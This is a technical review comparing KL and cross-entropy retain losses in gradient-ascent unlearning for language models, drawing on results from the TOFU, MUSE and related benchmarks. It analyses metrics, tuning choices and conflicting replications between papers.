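Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* that a small retain set cannot represent everything a model knows. Their example is GA+KL applied to a forget document about Isaac Newton. After five passes, the model did not give Newton's date of birth, as intended, and still answered correctly about Aristotle, whom the retain set covered. But it also answered that it did not know when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was born, and the retain set did not cover him. After ten passes, it answered all three questions by repeating "Christmas", the day Newton was born.

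One set of answers is weak evidence, but the order of the losses is what we would expect from free directions. Ji and colleagues also found that the next-token loss on TOFU data left out of the retain set rose during training with NPO and a KL term. To fix this without retraining the main model, they train a small assistant model to memorize the forget set and have no knowledge of the retain set, then subtract a multiple of its logits from the main model's.

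Even with TOFU, which supplies the exact retain set, the KL term can miss most of the retained data. The program draws no more retained examples than forget examples, so five passes over the smallest forget set, which has 40 question–answer pairs, use at most 200 of the 3,960 retained pairs in the KL term and leave out about 95%.

Klochkov replaces the benchmark's retain set with general web text of the kind used in pretraining. This suits the KL term, which needs only contexts in which to compare the two models, not correct answers. The text is plentiful, and a developer can reuse it for the next deletion request. One version of the method reduced the model's ability to answer questions about the forget set without a dramatic loss on the MUSE benchmark's own utility measure. Despite the wider coverage, however, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell.

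### The case for each retain loss

Ji and colleagues' objection applies to cross-entropy as much as to KL, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Yao and colleagues first made the case for KL. They found that cross-entropy on normal data preserved normal behaviour poorly and that KL worked best. They observed this with OPT-1.3B and give no figures for the comparison. Their normal data did not have to come from the model's training set. Cross-entropy on unfamiliar answers teaches the model new content and a new style, while KL uses the same answers only as contexts. This difference may explain much of the gap they saw, and it would matter less on TOFU, where the model has already memorized the retained answers. Klochkov writes that experiments often favour KL, but cites Yao and colleagues and MUSE for this, which adds no separate evidence.

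Wang and colleagues unlearned 5% of TOFU's authors from Llama 2 7B with NPO and measured how far each retain term's gradient pointed towards lower loss on retained data. Cross-entropy and KL both helped, and KL had the larger effect. A third option, which holds the model's internal representations in place, was unstable. They recommend KL as the default. But they gave every term a weight of one, and doubling the weight on cross-entropy would double its immediate effect, so part of KL's advantage may be due to scale. In their tests, adding the KL term to plain ascent also didn't stop utility from falling to zero on the larger forget sets.

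Singh and colleagues also report that a model trained with KL gives better replies than one trained with gradient difference. But their KL baseline replaces ascent with training towards a refusal, so the comparison changes both terms and cannot isolate the effect of the retain loss.

KL looks like the safer choice when the retained text is general prose or comes from outside the training data. The cross-entropy target contains nothing the original model learned about the forget set, an advantage that none of these experiments tests. Suppose a retained question asks who won a prize, and the original model gives the correct author a probability of 0.8 and an author from the forget set 0.1. The KL term penalizes removing that second guess, although a model retrained without the forget set would never make it.

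## Results on TOFU, MUSE and later benchmarks

Most of the evidence on GA+KL comes from two 2024 benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE. On TOFU, the method usually makes the model collapse. In MUSE's own results, the model stays usable but still shows clear traces of the forget set. However, when another group ran GA+KL on MUSE in 2026, the model collapsed.

### How TOFU measures forgetting

Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent TOFU's 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Since the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark. They trained Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs, and tried to make each model forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

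Forget quality starts from a "truth ratio" for each question in the forget set. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer in the same wording names romance. For a question x, the ratio compares five such wrong answers ŷ_i with a reworded correct answer ỹ:

$$R(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat y_i \mid x)^{1/|\hat y_i|}}{P(\tilde y \mid x)^{1/|\tilde y|}},$$

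where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents keep long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. A model that knows the fact has a low ratio, while a retrained model has no reason to favour the correct answer.

Maini and colleagues compute the ratios for both the unlearned and the retrained model and compare them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and forget quality is the test's p-value. With n questions per model, the p-value falls below 0.05 when D exceeds about 1.36√(2/n). That limit is 0.30 for the 1% task (40 questions), 0.14 for the 5% task (200) and 0.10 for the 10% task (400). A model with a gap of 0.2 would therefore pass on the 1% task and fail on the other two, so scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.

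Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which come from measuring three metrics on each of retained authors, real authors and general facts. The metrics are the probability of the correct answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one, and a rescaled truth ratio. A single low number pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. If eight of the nine are 0.8 and the last is 0.01, utility is 0.08, although the ordinary average would be 0.71.

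The two scores need to be read together. Maini and colleagues point out that a model that writes gibberish can have high forget quality, because it may give correct and incorrect answers similar probabilities, much as a retrained model does.

### Results on TOFU

Maini and colleagues ran every baseline for five epochs (passes over the forget set) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They also tried lower rates, but the weights barely changed at 10⁻⁶. On the 1% task, no baseline reached a forget quality of 0.05, and ten epochs did not help Phi-1.5, the only model they tested for that long. On the larger tasks, utility fell sharply. Some models wrote gibberish after two epochs, even when the method used retained data or the original model. For example, after two epochs of GA+KL, Llama 2 answered a question about an invented author's literary future with a sentence about a successful series that ended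 in "running running running".

The number of updates probably explains part of this pattern. Five epochs give five to ten updates on the 1% task and about 60 on the 10% task, so the same number of epochs can be too few for one task and too many for another.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 2 7B Chat for ten epochs, with five random seeds and a weight of one on both terms of GA+KL. Some older baselines now passed 0.05 on the 1% task, but only NPO-based methods passed on the 5% task. On the 10% task, only NPO with cross-entropy on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's utility. GA+KL stayed below the threshold.

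Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at the epoch where each had its highest forget quality. This helps methods that collapse later, and a developer could not select the epoch this way without a retrained model to compare against. GA+KL still failed on the larger tasks. However, they checked those tasks only once per epoch, or about every 6 or 12 updates, so they could have missed a better stopping point in between.

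Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GA+KL as a baseline in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, which also covers a newer model. Their own method trains a model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is spread more evenly over the text. They ran GA+KL for five epochs and scored it from 0 to 100, a different scale from TOFU's. Their utility score adds measures such as the variety of words in an answer. Their "forget efficacy" score rewards wrong answers on the forget set but also requires varied wording, and it doesn't use a retrained model.

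| Model and task | GA+KL: utility | GA+KL: forget efficacy | NPO+KL: utility | NPO+KL: forget efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 1% | 67.8 | 68.7 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, 5% | 20.1 | 5.4 | 57.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, 10% | 54.4 | 11.2 | 57.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1% | 36.3 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5% | 36.3 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10% | 54.4 | 1.9 | 65.5 | 57.5 |

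Before unlearning, Llama 2 had a utility of 75.8. On the smallest task, GA+KL did about as well on Llama 2 as NPO with the same KL term, but its utility on Llama 3.1 was far lower. On the larger tasks, its low forget efficacy comes from repetitive output. After the 5% task, Llama 2 assigned almost no probability to the correct answers, and its output scored 1.1 out of 100 for variety of wording.

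Oddly, GA+KL kept more utility on the 10% task than on the 5% task. The larger task allows twice as many updates, which may have given the KL term time to restore the retained answers. Zare Zade and colleagues do not test this explanation.

### MUSE's measures and its News results

MUSE uses longer and more natural texts. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on BBC news articles from after August 2023, and another seven-billion-parameter model, ICLM-7B, on the Harry Potter books and articles from a fan wiki. The wiki articles are the retain set for the books. Four measures cover the quality of unlearning:

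- Verbatim memorization is the overlap between the true continuation of a forget text and the model's continuation, given the opening of the text.
- Knowledge memorization is the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers to questions about the forget set.
- Privacy leakage measures how well an attacker can tell forget texts from similar texts that the model never trained on.
- Utility is the same question-answering score on the retain set. The KL term uses separate retained text, so training does not optimize directly for the test.

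The privacy attack uses the probabilities of the least likely tokens in each text, because a model tends to give even unusual tokens a fairly high probability in text it was trained on. Lee and colleagues compute the AUC, the chance that these tokens get lower probabilities in a random forget text than in a random unseen one. It is 0.47 for the retrained News model, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and almost zero for the original model. Privacy leakage is the percentage by which an unlearned model's AUC differs from the retrained model's. Large negative values indicate under-unlearning, large positive values excessive unlearning, and the target range is −5 to 5.

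Lee and colleagues ran each training-based method for up to ten epochs. Their rule was to stop at the first epoch where utility fell below the retrained model's, or to take the tenth epoch if it never did. Their July 2024 preprint gives these scores for News:

| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
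| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| GA+KL | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO+KL | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

GA+KL closed 82% of the gap between the original and the retrained model on verbatim memorization, 44% on knowledge and only 4% on privacy. Its privacy score corresponds to an AUC of about 0.02, so an attacker given one forget article and one unseen article could pick out the forget article about 98% of the time. Unlearning also reduced the model's utility by about a fifth.

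Plain gradient ascent came close to the privacy target, but the resulting model could not answer any questions, so the privacy score means little without the utility score.

The 95% confidence interval for GA+KL's knowledge score is 43.1 to 56.9, entirely above the retrained model's interval of 26.8 to 39.5. These intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't measure how much the score would vary between training runs.

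On MUSE, NPO+KL scored almost the same as GA+KL, although the two forget losses behave very differently on TOFU. Perhaps the KL term was strong enough on MUSE to matter more than the choice of forget loss.

### The Books results and the limits of MUSE

On Books, GA+KL reduced verbatim memorization from 99.8 to 16.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3. Knowledge of the books fell from 59.4 to 21.9, below the retrained model's 28.9. Utility fell from 66.9 to 37.2, and privacy leakage was −40.2, which still indicated under-unlearning. Plain ascent again had a utility of zero, and gradient difference kept only 10.7.

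The epochs that Lee and colleagues list are hard to reconcile with their stopping rule. On Books, the original model's utility of 66.9 is already below the retrained model's 74.5, so the rule should stop training after one epoch unless utility first rises. Yet the GA+KL scores come from the fifth epoch. On News, they come from the tenth, so under the rule GA+KL must have kept a utility of at least 55.0 for nine epochs and then lost ten points in the last one, which is possible but surprising.

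MUSE also tests only a small part of what the model should forget. The News forget set has 0.8 million tokens, and the answer to each knowledge question is one short phrase from a randomly chosen excerpt, so a model with a low score may still remember other parts of the set. These four measures don't test whether the forgetting lasts, and forgotten content can return after further training.

Lee and colleagues tested larger requests by expanding the News forget set to 3.3 million tokens, and repeated requests by asking for four sets of 0.8 million tokens to be unlearned one after another. Utility tended to fall in both cases for gradient ascent, NPO and their versions with a retain term.

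### Conflicting results on MUSE

Zare Zade and colleagues also ran GA+KL on both MUSE corpora, and its utility fell to zero on each.

| Corpus and run | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2024 | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| News, 2026 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 43.9 | 0.0 |
| Books, 2024 | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| Books, 2026 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.9 | 0.0 |

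The main training settings do not explain the conflicting results on News, because both groups used Llama 2 7B, AdamW, a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 32 and ten epochs. Their original models also scored within one point of each other on all four measures.

On Books, the 2024 scores come from the fifth epoch, while Zare Zade and colleagues describe ten epochs and no stopping rule. Their original model also scored lower on knowledge of the books, at 47.1 compared with 59.4 for the 2024 model. Longer training could explain the collapse on this corpus, but neither group reports GA+KL's scores for each epoch.

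The strength of the KL term may explain the News results, but this is conjecture. Neither paper states the weight it gave the term. Zare Zade and colleagues give a formula that averages the divergence over tokens, while Lee and colleagues describe their term only in words. If one implementation summed over tokens and the other averaged, their KL terms for a 2,048-token text would differ by a factor of 2,048. A difference that large could easily turn collapse into under-unlearning.

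The NPO results fit this explanation. In the 2026 run on News, NPO+KL kept a utility of 49.3 while GA+KL fell to zero, whereas in 2024 the two were almost identical. A much stronger KL term in the 2024 run would have kept both models close to the original. Stronger forgetting by both methods in 2026 would not explain the difference, because NPO+KL forgot less in that run, with a knowledge score of 56.2 compared with 49.0 in 2024.

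A third paper, *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026), lists News scores for GA+KL that match those of Lee and colleagues to the decimal on all four measures. An independent run would be very unlikely to match so exactly, so the paper probably adds no evidence for the 2024 result.

### Real people and hazardous knowledge

Both benchmarks fine-tune a model on new material shortly before unlearning that material. Zare Zade and colleagues also tried to remove Llama 3 8B Instruct's strong existing knowledge of real people. After GA+KL, the model's answers about those people had no variety, and its utility on questions about similar people fell from 61.4 to 43.7.

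In the same experiment, the measured damage depended on the test. The model's score fell from 75.5% to 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 63.8% to 58.4% on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test. With NPO+KL, the score fell less on GSM8K, to 67.1%, than on MMLU, where it fell to 51.8%. GSM8K requires a model to write out a solution, so it may reveal damage to coherent writing that a multiple-choice test misses.

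The closest evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from a test of Yao and colleagues' full method, which adds random answers to GA+KL. Zare Zade and colleagues applied it to Zephyr 7B and tested the model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. The biology score fell only from 64.3% to 59.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.5% to 44.7%. RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on dangerous text towards a random direction, did better on both, reducing the biology score to 31.2% and leaving MMLU at 57.0%. The random answers in Yao and colleagues' method make this an imperfect test of GA+KL.

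### Early stopping and fair tuning

The learning rate and the stopping point largely determine the result of any ascent-based method. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) runs most of its methods on TOFU for ten epochs but stops plain ascent after 2.5, since the full ten would destroy the model's utility. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), whose baselines include a retain-side KL term, instead uses the same number of steps, batch size and learning-rate scale across methods. Equal budgets can be unfair to ascent, because a number of steps that suits a bounded loss can be far too many for it.

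The right learning rate also depends on the data. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tunes its baselines in two stages and uses a learning rate for gradient difference that is ten times smaller on RWKU, a benchmark about real people, than on TOFU. It cites earlier findings that gradient difference needs much smaller steps on RWKU to remain stable.

New methods sometimes receive more careful tuning than GA+KL does. Zare Zade and colleagues list a forget weight of 0.3 on MUSE News and 0.001 on MUSE Books for their own method with a KL term, but describe no such adjustment for GA+KL. If gradient ascent also needs a much smaller weight on Books, a fixed weight of one could explain its collapse there. In their experiment with real people, they did tune the baselines, choosing from two training lengths and three learning rates.

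Gradient difference, the method most similar to GA+KL, looks much better after tuning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tests seven retain weights for it, from 0.5 to 10. Dorna and colleagues choose settings on TOFU by the harmonic mean of two scores, one for removing memorized content and one for utility. They leave out privacy because measuring it requires a retrained model. By this standard, gradient difference came first, with 0.97 for removal, 0.79 for utility and 0.87 overall, while NPO scored 0.69 overall. Dorna and colleagues attribute its lead to the absence of a privacy score, which would have penalized it for forgetting too much.

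So ascent with a retain term can keep most of a model's utility on TOFU when it is tuned for that purpose. No search over the KL weight was reported for any of the GA+KL results on TOFU and MUSE above, so they may understate what the method can do.
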